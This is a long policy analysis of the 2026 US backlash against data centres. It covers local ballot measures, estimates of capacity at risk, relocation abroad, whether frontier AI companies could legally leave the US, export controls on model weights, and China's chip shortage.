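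Voters also decided dozens of local measures. Press reports give totals from 38 to 50, mostly because they count different things. Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, found 41 measures in 38 places on 3 November, and voters favoured limits in 40 of the 41, as National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) also reports. Ballotpedia's figure of "at least 50" covers all of 2026, and voters favoured limits in 46 of the 47 measures decided by 4 November, according to Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*. The polling firm Redbud Consulting counted 38 contests because it included only those with complete results the next day (Herrera (2026), in *After the midterms, Big Tech's AI data center problem*). Other trackers list 45 or 47, probably because they include more kinds of measure. In every count, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra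 review of large industrial projects.

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstates what the other places voted for by describing them all as having banned data centres or halted every planned one. Ballotpedia's breakdown in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, all in Maine. Many of the rest set zoning requirements or gave residents a say. In Grove City, Ohio, for example, projects above 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day now need approval.

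Still, a partial ban can keep out frontier AI entirely. The most common measure in the Midwest was a cap of 25 megawatts, while a leading AI cluster can need 300. In Trenton, Ohio, nearly 80% of voters backed such a cap in the hope of blocking an 18-building Amazon campus. Officials in other towns will also have noticed the recall election in Piqua, Ohio, where voters removed the mayor and two commissioners who had supported a $1 billion Meta data centre.

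But these places are small. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, counted 265,967 votes across all the local measures, 77% of them for restrictions. A developer that loses in Trenton can try thousands of other American towns.

### How much capacity is at risk

Governors have more power over developers than towns do, because they appoint utility regulators and influence permits and tax breaks across a whole state. Several organisations have calculated the share of planned capacity in states where the politics changed. The National puts it at 37%. Goldman Sachs's figure is 45%, according to CoinGape's *Goldman Sachs Warns Democratic Wins Could Threaten 45% of US Data Center* and Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora*, which also includes a count based on data from Modo Energy. Slade and colleagues, who write for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union,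 give another figure. The highest, 77%, is in Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026).

| Estimate | Share | States counted | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunnucks (Modo Energy data) | 26% | Governor-elect plans an immediate halt | 633 GW of new capacity |
| The National | 37% | The five governorships that Democrats gained | Planned capacity |
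| Slade and colleagues | 41% | Pro-moratorium candidates won the governorship | Data centres awaiting construction |
| CoinGape (Goldman Sachs) | 45% | Not listed | Planned expansion |
| Rystad Energy | 77% | All with a Democratic governor from January | 300 GW announced for 2027–2030 |

The 37% figure includes Iowa and Nevada regardless of what their new governors intend, and leaves out New York and Oregon, which already have statewide restrictions but did not change party. Texas accounts for 22.8 of the 37 percentage points. Goldman's 45% could be higher because it covers more states or comes from a different database. The reason is unclear without Goldman's list of states, so the two figures should not be read as a range for the same quantity.

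None of the five figures is an estimate of how much capacity opposition will stop. Rystad Energy's 77%, for example, amounts to about 231 of the 300 gigawatts that companies have announced, but the firm expects them to add only 121 gigawatts nationwide by the end of 2030, because many announcements are speculative. Only 16% of that, or about 19 gigawatts, still needs approval and is therefore exposed to political change. If Hinojosa's pause lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027, the firm predicts that it will delay about 3 gigawatts. If such pauses continue for another year, installed capacity at the end of 2029 would be 4% lower, at 170 gigawatts instead of 177, and most of the delayed capacity would be running by the end of 2030.

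The local moratoriums have had even less effect. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, checked them against the records of individual projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports its finding that about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in areas with local moratoriums, but that only 1.5 gigawatts were likely to be delayed by them. New York's pause was likely to delay another 0.8 gigawatts.

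A moratorium delays a project only if it covers the project's site, is still in force when the project needs approval, and applies to an approval the project doesn't already have. Most moratoriums failed to meet at least one of these conditions. One in Pennsylvania delayed a project because the township adopted it just before the developer, NorthPoint, applied for its permit. NorthPoint is still pursuing the project.

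An audit of moratoriums would miss any project that opponents held up in another way. In New Mexico, for instance, Oracle invoked force majeure, a contract clause for events outside a company's control, after environmental groups and regulators made it hard to secure power for a campus meant for OpenAI. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows local disputes, counted 45 projects, worth about $68 billion in total, that opponents disrupted between April and June.

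Yet US data centre capacity under construction rose 48% between December and June, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield reported in The National. In October Goldman Sachs raised its forecast of total capacity at the end of 2026 by 5 gigawatts, to 64, and cut its forecast for the end of 2027 by 5 gigawatts, to 90.

The projects due in 2027 are mostly safe because builders have already started them. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, SemiAnalysis's pre-election forecast (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), found that about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due that year in the top 20 states was under construction. The 62.2 gigawatts forecast for 2028 are more exposed, since construction had not begun on most of those projects. By the forecast's calculations, if a candidate who wanted a pause won in every state where one was running, those states would hold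 roughly 30 gigawatts of the 2028 capacity. If the less restrictive candidates won, the figure would be 5.7 gigawatts. Texas accounts for about 18 gigawatts of the 2028 total, close to 30%, so Hinojosa's victory there brought the result much closer to the higher figure.

Those gigawatts are in states with a pause, but many of the projects will have their permits before the pause starts, so Rystad Energy expects a delay of only 3 gigawatts. The two firms disagree much more about how much companies would build anyway. Rystad Energy expects about 72 gigawatts in 2027 and 2028 together, while SemiAnalysis expects about 100. They may define capacity differently, but a gap that size makes the effect of any pause hard to detect in the totals.

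Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, reportedly estimated that a one-year moratorium in one state would delay AI progress by hours. ITPro's *The great data center backlash threatens to disrupt the future* reports this second-hand from a technology executive, who reasons that AI systems need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability and that companies rebuild blocked sites elsewhere. The first reason is weaker for frontier AI, because developers generally use efficiency gains to build more capable systems with all the compute they can get. The second assumes that the capacity moves, so the estimate is not evidence that it does.

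Higher costs may outlast the pauses. For contracts signed from January, Virginia will require data centres to commit to paying for grid capacity for 14 years and to put up collateral of as much as $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt site. Rystad Energy says similar rules already cover states with more than half of planned capacity, and that both parties support them. Such rules let a company that is sure it will use the power pay and build, but speculative developers will probably drop out.

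### The next county, the next state

A company facing a hostile town can look for a site just outside it. SpaceX plans to build on land that Brownsville, Texas, removed from its city limits, so the city's moratorium does not cover it. Local governments in Michigan have enacted 45 moratoriums, but SemiAnalysis found that these would delay practically no planned capacity. Some developers are also talking about expanding their existing campuses, where they have already overcome the main opposition. Archie Hall of The Economist, who visited Michigan and Ohio, guessed that the moratoriums affect where companies build data centres more than whether they build them.

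Moving to another state is the next option, and it was common before the election. Nickelsburg reports in *How the blue wave affects Microsoft and Amazon's data center ambitions* that the two companies had been expanding beyond the Pacific Northwest into states such as Ohio, Georgia and Texas, in search of fewer barriers and easier access to electricity. All three states have now elected governors who promised pauses. Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch told her that Texas "was supposed to be the backup option of everyone". Opposition developed there within a few years of the industry's arrival, and it may do so again in the next state.

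Some companies build their own power stations, which lets them avoid the queue for a grid connection and partly addresses the complaint about household bills. Microsoft's planned two-gigawatt campus in Pecos, Texas, would run on a gas plant built with Chevron. Data centres making up about half of the capacity planned in Texas would generate at least some of their own power. But Abbott's September freeze affected these sites too, because it applied to the environmental regulator that issues permits for gas plants. The plants also pollute the air, which gives neighbours another reason to object.

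Stanislav Kazanov of the software consultancy Innowise expects companies to try friendlier states, federal land and self-powered sites before they go abroad. Some of the other business people in Sunnucks's article about a "diaspora" suggest foreign destinations. Arnold Platz, who runs a technology company in Hungary, recommends Hungary and Poland, and Aaron Henry, who runs a communications firm in Thailand, expects Thailand, India and Malaysia to gain. All of these forecasts are opinion, and none of the forecasters names an American project that opponents pushed abroad. Even Platz calls the trend "diversification, not an exodus", because the capital, chips and customers are in the United States.

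This order depends on restrictions differing from place to place. The proposed federal moratorium would close all the domestic options at once and leave only foreign sites, which President Trump's threatened tax on foreign data centres could make expensive.

### Google in Malaysia and Anthropic's prospectus

On 4 November, the day after the election, Google announced that it would spend $15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028. Sunnucks presents this as an example of companies looking abroad because of American resistance. Google's earlier announcements make it very unlikely that the investment was a direct response to the election. The company had set out plans to invest in Malaysia three years earlier (Google, 2023), committed $2 billion to a first data centre there in May 2024 (Google Cloud, *Advancing Malaysia Together*, 2024), and broke ground in Selangor that October (Google, 2024).

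The new money is for more campuses in Selangor and the neighbouring state of Negeri Sembilan. It also pays for a reservoir and a water treatment plant, a $160 million project that Google announced on 2 November, before Americans voted, according to Infobae's *Google invertirá USD 15.000 millones en Malasia para centros de datos* (2026). Google would have had to start planning all this before the vote.

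American opposition had been growing for months, so it could still have influenced the size of Google's plan, which is more than seven times the 2024 commitment. Google's public reasons all concern Malaysia, including its development priorities and fast-growing digital economy. But if avoiding American opposition was also a reason, Google would have little to gain from telling American politicians.

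Anthropic has been more open about its reasons. It is preparing to sell shares to the public, and American law requires it to disclose its risks to investors. According to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*, the company says in its filing that most of its data centres are in the United States, which exposes it to moratoriums, and that it is expanding abroad partly to reduce this dependence. Raimonde, in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, quotes its statement that data centre development has "prompted public controversy and regulatory scrutiny". Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November, so these plans also came before the election, but after the backlash had begun.

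This is the clearest evidence that a leading developer sees opposition at home as a reason to build data centres abroad. But so far Anthropic has only letters of intent for foreign sites, according to *Le géant de l'IA Anthropic reconnaît une perte nette colossale* (2026), and such letters seldom oblige anyone to build. Companies also tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, because investors can sue over the ones they leave out. Anthropic had another reason to look abroad, since it wanted more compute than its main cloud suppliers would provide.

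Its largest reported commitments are in the places it warns about. They include a $50 billion partnership for sites in Texas and New York, a $35 billion agreement for a data centre in Nueces County, Texas, and a $9.1 billion agreement for a campus in Rockdale, Texas.

### Training and serving users

Distance matters less for some data centres than for others. Light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, so a round trip between Virginia and Malaysia takes at least 150 milliseconds. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot to write a page would hardly notice the delay. Someone talking to a voice assistant might, and the delay could add up for a program that makes hundreds of short requests one after another.

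Kazanov expects training to leave the country before the work of serving American users does, because nobody is waiting for an answer while a model trains. Thomas Anglero, who heads an AI company in Norway, told Sunnucks that Anthropic and OpenAI need data centres in the United States because of these delays, though his point applies mainly to serving users.

If Kazanov is right, opposition would push training out of the United States, while towns would keep many of the data centres they dislike. Training is the part of the work that matters most to the argument about frontier AI. But developers also have reasons to keep it in the United States. A frontier training run needs a huge number of advanced chips working closely together, and American export controls can stop those chips from leaving the country. A developer training abroad would also have to store its most valuable model weights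 in a foreign building.

Google Cloud's 2024 announcement of its Malaysian project described a service for local companies and public bodies that want fast responses and control over where their data is stored. American firms would build data centres like this as their foreign business grew, even without opposition at home, so the project is not evidence that AI training is leaving the United States.

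### Opposition in the host countries

Few countries could absorb much of the American building programme. Companies plan a little over 6 gigawatts in Malaysia in total, according to *Google вложит $15 млрд в дата-центры Малайзии* (2026), a Russian news article. That is about a tenth of what SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2028 alone. A Texas pause might delay 3 gigawatts, which is very small next to American forecasts but would increase Malaysia's plans by half if it moved there.

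Malaysia's government is already worried about how much electricity and water data centres will use. The deputy prime minister told parliament in July that they would use a third of the country's energy by 2035, and the government said it would approve only projects with enough electricity and water. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Google had accepted his government's conditions, under which the company will pay for all of its power and hand the new waterworks over to the state government. Many American candidates campaigned on much the same terms.

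Other Asian countries on the consultants' lists have had disputes too. In India, people protested against a separate $15 billion Google data centre because they feared for their water supply, and residents of the Indonesian island of Batam have complained of water cuts as data centres spread. Thailand, which Henry expects to gain, has temporarily halted data centre construction, according to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026). So has Hamilton, Ontario, although Canada's hydropower makes the country an obvious place to build.

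The Nordic countries have cool weather and plenty of power, but also strict planning law. In October a Finnish regulator ordered Google to stop work at two sites until it had finished the required environmental assessments, according to Fakti.bg's *Google to Invest $15 Billion in Malaysia*. Demand is moving from Germany, France and Britain to Scandinavia, Hungary, Greece and Portugal, partly because of political resistance, according to a report by the consultancy Kearney, summarised by Sunnucks. If so, the opposition is mostly moving projects from one European democracy to another.

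Barnes (2026) suggests in *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* that technology companies may look to Latin America for a "more pliant environment". This is close to the claim that projects go where governments are less responsive, but most Latin American governments also have to win elections. Kazanov names Mexico, where companies would at least be close to American users.

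The Gulf monarchies fit the argument better. They have money and cheap energy, and voters cannot remove their rulers. Platz mentions them first among the foreign options. Sunnucks's article leaves out the 2026 Iran war, which gives lenders and insurers a reason to hesitate over expensive data centres within range of Iranian missiles. It is unclear how much investment the war has put off.

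## Could a leading AI developer leave the country?

Anthropic's plans for data centres abroad would leave the company itself in San Francisco, under American law. Moving the company would be a much bigger step, and *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that no leading developer is likely to manage it. Redwood accepts that a company might badly want to go, perhaps to escape strict federal rules or an administration that was using its powers to punish it, but argues that the president could stop it under existing laws and probably would.

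### What would have to move

Redwood Research considers a company that leaves to escape the American government's control. A developer that moved its headquarters to London but kept renting computers from Amazon would not escape, because Washington could still give orders to Amazon. To become independent, the developer would have to move its chips, money, staff and intellectual property abroad, above all its model weights.

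The chips are the hardest to move. Much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to cloud companies that would stay behind. Smuggling would not replace that compute. Epoch AI's middle estimate for all the compute smuggled into China through 2025 is about two-fifths of what OpenAI alone uses. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, while a departing developer would need to move far more from a few closely watched buildings. It would also have to move hundreds or thousands of employees without anyone noticing.

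A desperate company could abandon its American chips and start again abroad. It would need new chips, and chip manufacturers everywhere depend on American equipment and software. The US government could threaten to cut off any manufacturer that supplied the company. The company would also lose its American investors and access to any international bank that wants to do business in the United States, which would make it hard even to pay salaries. Redwood Research thinks a developer that left this way would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead.

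### The law on chips and weights

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, which rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, already cover advanced AI chips. Taking a controlled chip abroad counts as an export even if nobody sells it, so a developer could not avoid the rules by shipping its own chips to a new building it owned overseas. The administration can tighten the controls without asking Congress. An earlier change in licensing rules ended TerraPower's plan to build its reactor in China.

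Redwood Research writes that moving a company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal, but no standing rule clearly prohibits moving model weights. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have put weights on the export control list. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The government would probably have to issue a new order before it could stop a developer from copying its weights to a foreign server.

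On 12 June 2026, after the Redwood essay appeared, the government showed how quickly it can do this. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export either of its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "to any destination worldwide" or to give any foreign person access. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the copy in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. The letter followed reports that researchers had found a way round the safeguards that limited the models' use in cyber-attacks. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

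Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. Commerce can send one without publishing a draft or inviting comments. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time it had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the government had lifted the controls on both models by 1 July.

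Lawyers doubt that every part of the order was legal. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but not the model itself. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and the industry relied on those opinions, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Commerce would have had little need for the bill if it already had this power. The Senate had not passed it by 22 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres*.

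These doubts matter less for relocation, because a company that leaves has to transfer the weights themselves. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls. To stop a developer from leaving, the government would therefore not need the part of the June order that is most likely to fail in court.

The government's legal power to block a move could still depend on the destination. One of the two provisions that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a set of countries that includes China and Russia, so it would be a poor basis for stopping a move to Canada. The other is a better fit because it allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. No court has settled how far either provision reaches. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted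 the controls about a week later.

The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available. A developer might try to use this exemption by publishing its weights before it left, but its competitors could then download them.

### The law on money

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the legal basis for most American financial sanctions. After declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president can freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A developer could hardly leave without such transactions, since it would have to lease buildings, open bank accounts and probably find new investors. IEEPA could therefore stop a developer from moving even if it planned to leave all its chips behind.

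The Act also applies only to threats that come largely from outside the United States, but the decision to leave would be an American company's own. The government would have to argue that the danger was a foreign state gaining control of frontier AI. Redwood Research expects this argument to succeed because presidents have interpreted the condition broadly, which seems accurate.

IEEPA is a weaker basis than the export regulations for controlling weights. Congress amended it to protect "informational materials", a category meant for works such as books and films, and an AI model arguably qualifies, according to the Harvard Law Review. The exemption does not cover a company's bank balance. The export regulations are therefore better suited to controlling chips and weights, and IEEPA to controlling money.

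Neither law gives the president a general power to stop an American engineer from emigrating. IEEPA even exempts the ordinary costs of travel.

Redwood Research points out that stopping a company from leaving the country is much easier than nationalising it. A president can't seize a private company without Congress, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that might have allowed it have expired. An export order lets the owners keep the company and only prevents them from moving it abroad.

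### Leaving in pieces

A developer's best people could resign and start again in another country. Redwood Research accepts this, but argues that what these people remember would not be enough to compete with American companies that still had the weights, the chips and the money. That is probably true of a few dozen researchers, but less certain for a large group that a rich government was ready to supply with chips. The United States could put pressure on that government, though, as it has on allies that sold chip-making equipment to China.

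Controls on weights could even encourage some people to leave. Under the export regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents could therefore lose access to the models they work on. Rozenshtein warns that lasting controls would make it very difficult for American developers to recruit from abroad. Two weeks into the June dispute, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, which avoided part of this problem, but the exemption covered only Mythos 5.

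A company could also leave gradually, by putting every new chip abroad and leaving its existing chips where they are. If its compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate at which world capacity has been growing, about 70% of it would be outside the United States after one year and 91% after two. Each foreign site would look like ordinary expansion, and the company could postpone moving its headquarters until little of its compute remained at home.

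The argument that companies cannot leave is weakest when the departure is gradual. Redwood Research argues that even a gradual departure would probably provoke the government, and that a company would still struggle to cut its ties to American banks and cloud providers. The company would also have to keep buying chips that depend on American technology, which would give officials many chances to intervene if they recognised in time that it was leaving. The Biden administration's export rule would have made a departure easier to recognise by requiring companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States, but the Trump administration rescinded it.

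### Would a president act?

The US government can choose whether to use any of these powers, and it has often chosen not to. It has allowed some sales of AI chips to China and supported large data centres in the Gulf, so it might also allow a leading AI developer to leave.

Redwood Research gives three reasons to expect otherwise. Chip exports earn money for American companies such as Nvidia, while a developer's departure would send profits to another country. Officials can defend exports as a way to make other countries rely on American technology, but they have no similar defence for losing a headquarters. They can also stop chip exports later if AI becomes more important to security, but can't easily bring back a company that has left. These are good reasons to treat relocation differently from offshore siting, but they do not show that the government would object to American-owned data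 centres abroad.

The government has been quick to use its powers against Anthropic in particular. Before the June order, the Pentagon threatened to cut the company out of defence contracts over a disagreement about how the military could use its models. Redwood Research infers that the response to a departure would be much harsher. Weeks after the order, officials pressed OpenAI to delay the public launch of its GPT-5.6 models, according to Stan (2026), in *Brad Smith*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that "without rules, businesses can't plan". Unpredictable orders like these show companies that the government would probably stop them from leaving, but also give them a reason to want to leave.

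A president friendly to AI developers might sympathise with those that wanted to build abroad if states or a Democratic Congress halted data centres against his wishes. But President Trump's reaction to the November elections suggests that he would still object.

### The "tremendous tax" on foreign data centres

On 20 November, at a White House press conference, Trump said that his administration would not let companies build data centres in other countries. He then said that they could, but that "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them if they do it." Mollman (2026) reported in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that Trump called this a "breaking story" that he had not yet told his own officials about. His one example was an unnamed project in Finland. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*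 that Google had announced a €13 billion investment there in September.

Trump gave no rate, start date or definition of a foreign data centre, and did not say which law he would use. None of the White House's releases that day set out a policy. As Bragg (2026) pointed out in *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, only Congress can impose federal taxes. Democrats will control both chambers from January.

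The International Emergency Economic Powers Act probably doesn't authorise Trump to tax foreign data centres, since the Supreme Court has already ruled against tariffs he imposed under it. Redwood Research argues that this ruling doesn't threaten its own case for using the act to stop a developer from leaving, because tariffs are taxes and blocking an exit is an outright restriction. If that distinction is right, Trump would find it harder to tax foreign data centres by himself than to ban the export of chips for them.

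Little followed in the next two days, and on Sunday 22 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CBS that he had not spoken to Trump about the proposal. He thought it was meant to prevent a major transfer of technology overseas, like the one that had happened with chip manufacturing. On the same programme, Smith said there was room to discuss keeping the training of the most advanced models in the United States. But he said most data centres provide services such as video and business software and "have to be located close to customers" (NDTV's *Microsoft Defends Overseas Data Centres After Trump Threatens Penalties*). Many countries also require companies to store some data locally. A tax on every foreign data centre would therefore fall on a lot of business that could not be done from the United States.

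At the press conference, Trump also told Americans not to reject data centres. "Make them pay you, make them pay your community, but don't shut them off," he said, as quoted in ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). If Texas or California didn't want them, he said, they would go to West Virginia. A government can thus oppose restrictions at home and still stop AI developers from leaving. States and towns decide most of the permits, while the federal government controls exports, so a country can restrict AI without letting it leave. The usual argument depends on the country doing both.

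Preventing American companies from building abroad would not necessarily protect the American lead. Suppose that state pauses stop an American company from building 3 gigawatts of data centres at home. If it built them in Finland instead, it would still control the compute, although the United States would lose jobs and some physical security. If a tax stopped that project too, American companies would control 3 gigawatts less capacity. Less development would move abroad, but rivals would have a larger share of the world's capacity than if the company had built in Finland. Trump justified the tax by saying that China would otherwise "take all of them", but he did not explain how China would gain control of a data centre in Finland.

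### When companies threatened to leave

Companies can gain from threatening to leave even if they never go. Redwood Research writes that AI companies have already tried to use threats to relocate as leverage against regulation, though it names no cases. OpenAI has been involved in at least three disputes of this kind.

In May 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. The Act became law in 2024. OpenAI opened several European offices and in July 2025 said it would sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. But OpenAI had lobbied officials not to class all general-purpose systems as high-risk, and the final law did not do so. Nobody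 can know how the company would have responded to a stricter law.

The next year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The warning was never tested, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost instead of the risks of how people used them. Newsom signed the lighter SB 53 in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco.

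In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if state officials blocked the company's plan to restructure as a more conventional business. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The following month California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, allowed a revised plan to proceed and announced that the company had committed to staying in the state as part of the deal.

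None of these disputes involved leaving the United States. Altman was talking about withdrawing a product from a market where OpenAI was not based, and the other two concerned a move to another state. Moving between states is far easier because it doesn't require an export licence for chips, and some companies do it. Elon Musk moved the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas after California passed a law he disliked about gender identity in schools, although SpaceX kept its large factory near Los Angeles. A threat to leave a state therefore deserves more attention than a threat to leave the country, although OpenAI did not carry out its threat to move to another state.

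### Rules that follow the customer

Moving also achieves little if the rule applies wherever a company is based. The EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including companies with no office in Europe. SB 1047 would have worked similarly. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied to OpenAI that the bill covered companies doing business in California, so moving their headquarters would not exempt them.

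Suppose that complying with such a rule costs a developer $300 million a year, and that before this cost it makes $2 billion a year in profit from customers in the territory. If it moves its headquarters and keeps those customers, it still pays the $300 million, plus the cost of moving. If it gives up the customers, it saves $300 million and loses $2 billion. Leaving the market is profitable only if complying costs more than the company makes there, and even then it doesn't need to move its staff.

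Italy provided a small test in 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, changed its privacy notices and age checks, and restored access about four weeks later.

A rule about sales has less effect on a model that the developer keeps for its own research, because the model has no customers. Such a rule also doesn't restrict where a company trains its models.

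A moratorium on data centres applies to land and buildings, so a company can avoid it by building abroad and still sell to Americans. This gives developers a much stronger reason to move computing capacity than a safety law like SB 1047 does, but not a reason to move their headquarters. If the export ban in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill worked, an American developer could avoid the moratorium only by finding chips that American law does not cover.

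## Would restrictions at home hand the lead to China?

Even if every American developer stayed in the country and built nothing abroad, a moratorium could increase China's share of AI development. That depends on whether Chinese developers can keep up their pace while American ones slow down.

### What China could gain from an American delay

Arnold Platz, the technology executive in Hungary, argues in an article by Sunnucks, *Advantage China?*, that China gains ground each month that American construction is delayed. He is most impressed by how fast China builds power plants, factories and grid connections. China also refines most of the critical minerals that go into servers.

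Beijing is considering spending about $295 billion on AI data centres over five years, with at least 80% of the hardware and software made in China, according to Stanislav Kazanov in the same article. A separate national venture fund of about $138 billion invests in AI, chips and quantum computing, according to King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* The Carnegie Endowment considers the American lead fragile because power shortages, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly constrain the United States while China mobilises.

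These sums are small compared with American spending. The $295 billion works out to $59 billion a year over five years, while Carnegie puts this year's spending by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion. Chinese companies also invest their own money. Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% in the July to September quarter, but only to $7.6 billion, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

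China's fast construction hasn't yet produced much AI capacity either. The market research firm ABI Research expects China to add 741 megawatts of AI-dedicated data centres in 2026, for a total of 3.1 gigawatts, and to reach 10.3 gigawatts by 2031. Rystad Energy estimates that a pause in Texas would delay about 3 gigawatts, four times what China is expected to add in 2026. The two firms may count capacity differently, but the comparison suggests that something other than construction speed is holding China back.

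### The shortage of chips

A data centre finished in twelve months is of little use without chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

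The Hudson Institute cites a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. By that estimate, Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the United States' 6.89 million.

China has enough electricity to partly make up for weak chips by using more of them, but Huawei can't make enough chips. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with the processor. Without foreign supplies of this memory, Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, according to Epoch AI. American controls on chip-making equipment also raise the cost of mass production.

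The software for Chinese chips is also unstable and poorly documented, so Chinese developers still prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a model at DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers.

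China has 10% of total compute and America has 72%. If Congress stopped all additions to American compute and China's grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent global rate, China would catch up in roughly 20 months. It could hardly grow that fast on Huawei's output, so the outcome of a long national moratorium would depend largely on whether China could get foreign chips.

### Renting American chips abroad

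Chinese companies already make up for part of the shortage by renting American chips abroad, as ByteDance does in Malaysia. The Institute for Progress estimated in October that this remote access would supply about 24% of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

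On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in China or another restricted country. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By comparison, a leading cluster can hold 200,000 chips.

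The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, so a Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. Those chips might be enough to serve users, but not to train a frontier model. The rule also covers customers that train or supply models for companies in restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so a Chinese company can't avoid it simply by hiring an intermediary.

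Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports. American companies can therefore build data centres in Malaysia without a licence as long as they don't rent much of the capacity to Chinese customers.

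Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay training of the company's next models. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, reports that lenders slowed or paused four loans worth $7.8 billion for Asian data centres serving Chinese companies, though none of the deals has collapsed.

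If the rule ended all remote access, China would lose at most about a quarter of its compute. By comparison, Rystad Energy's scenario of longer state pauses leaves American capacity 4% lower at the end of 2029. China's loss could be smaller because Commerce will consider licences case by case and Chinese companies can still lease data centres inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*.

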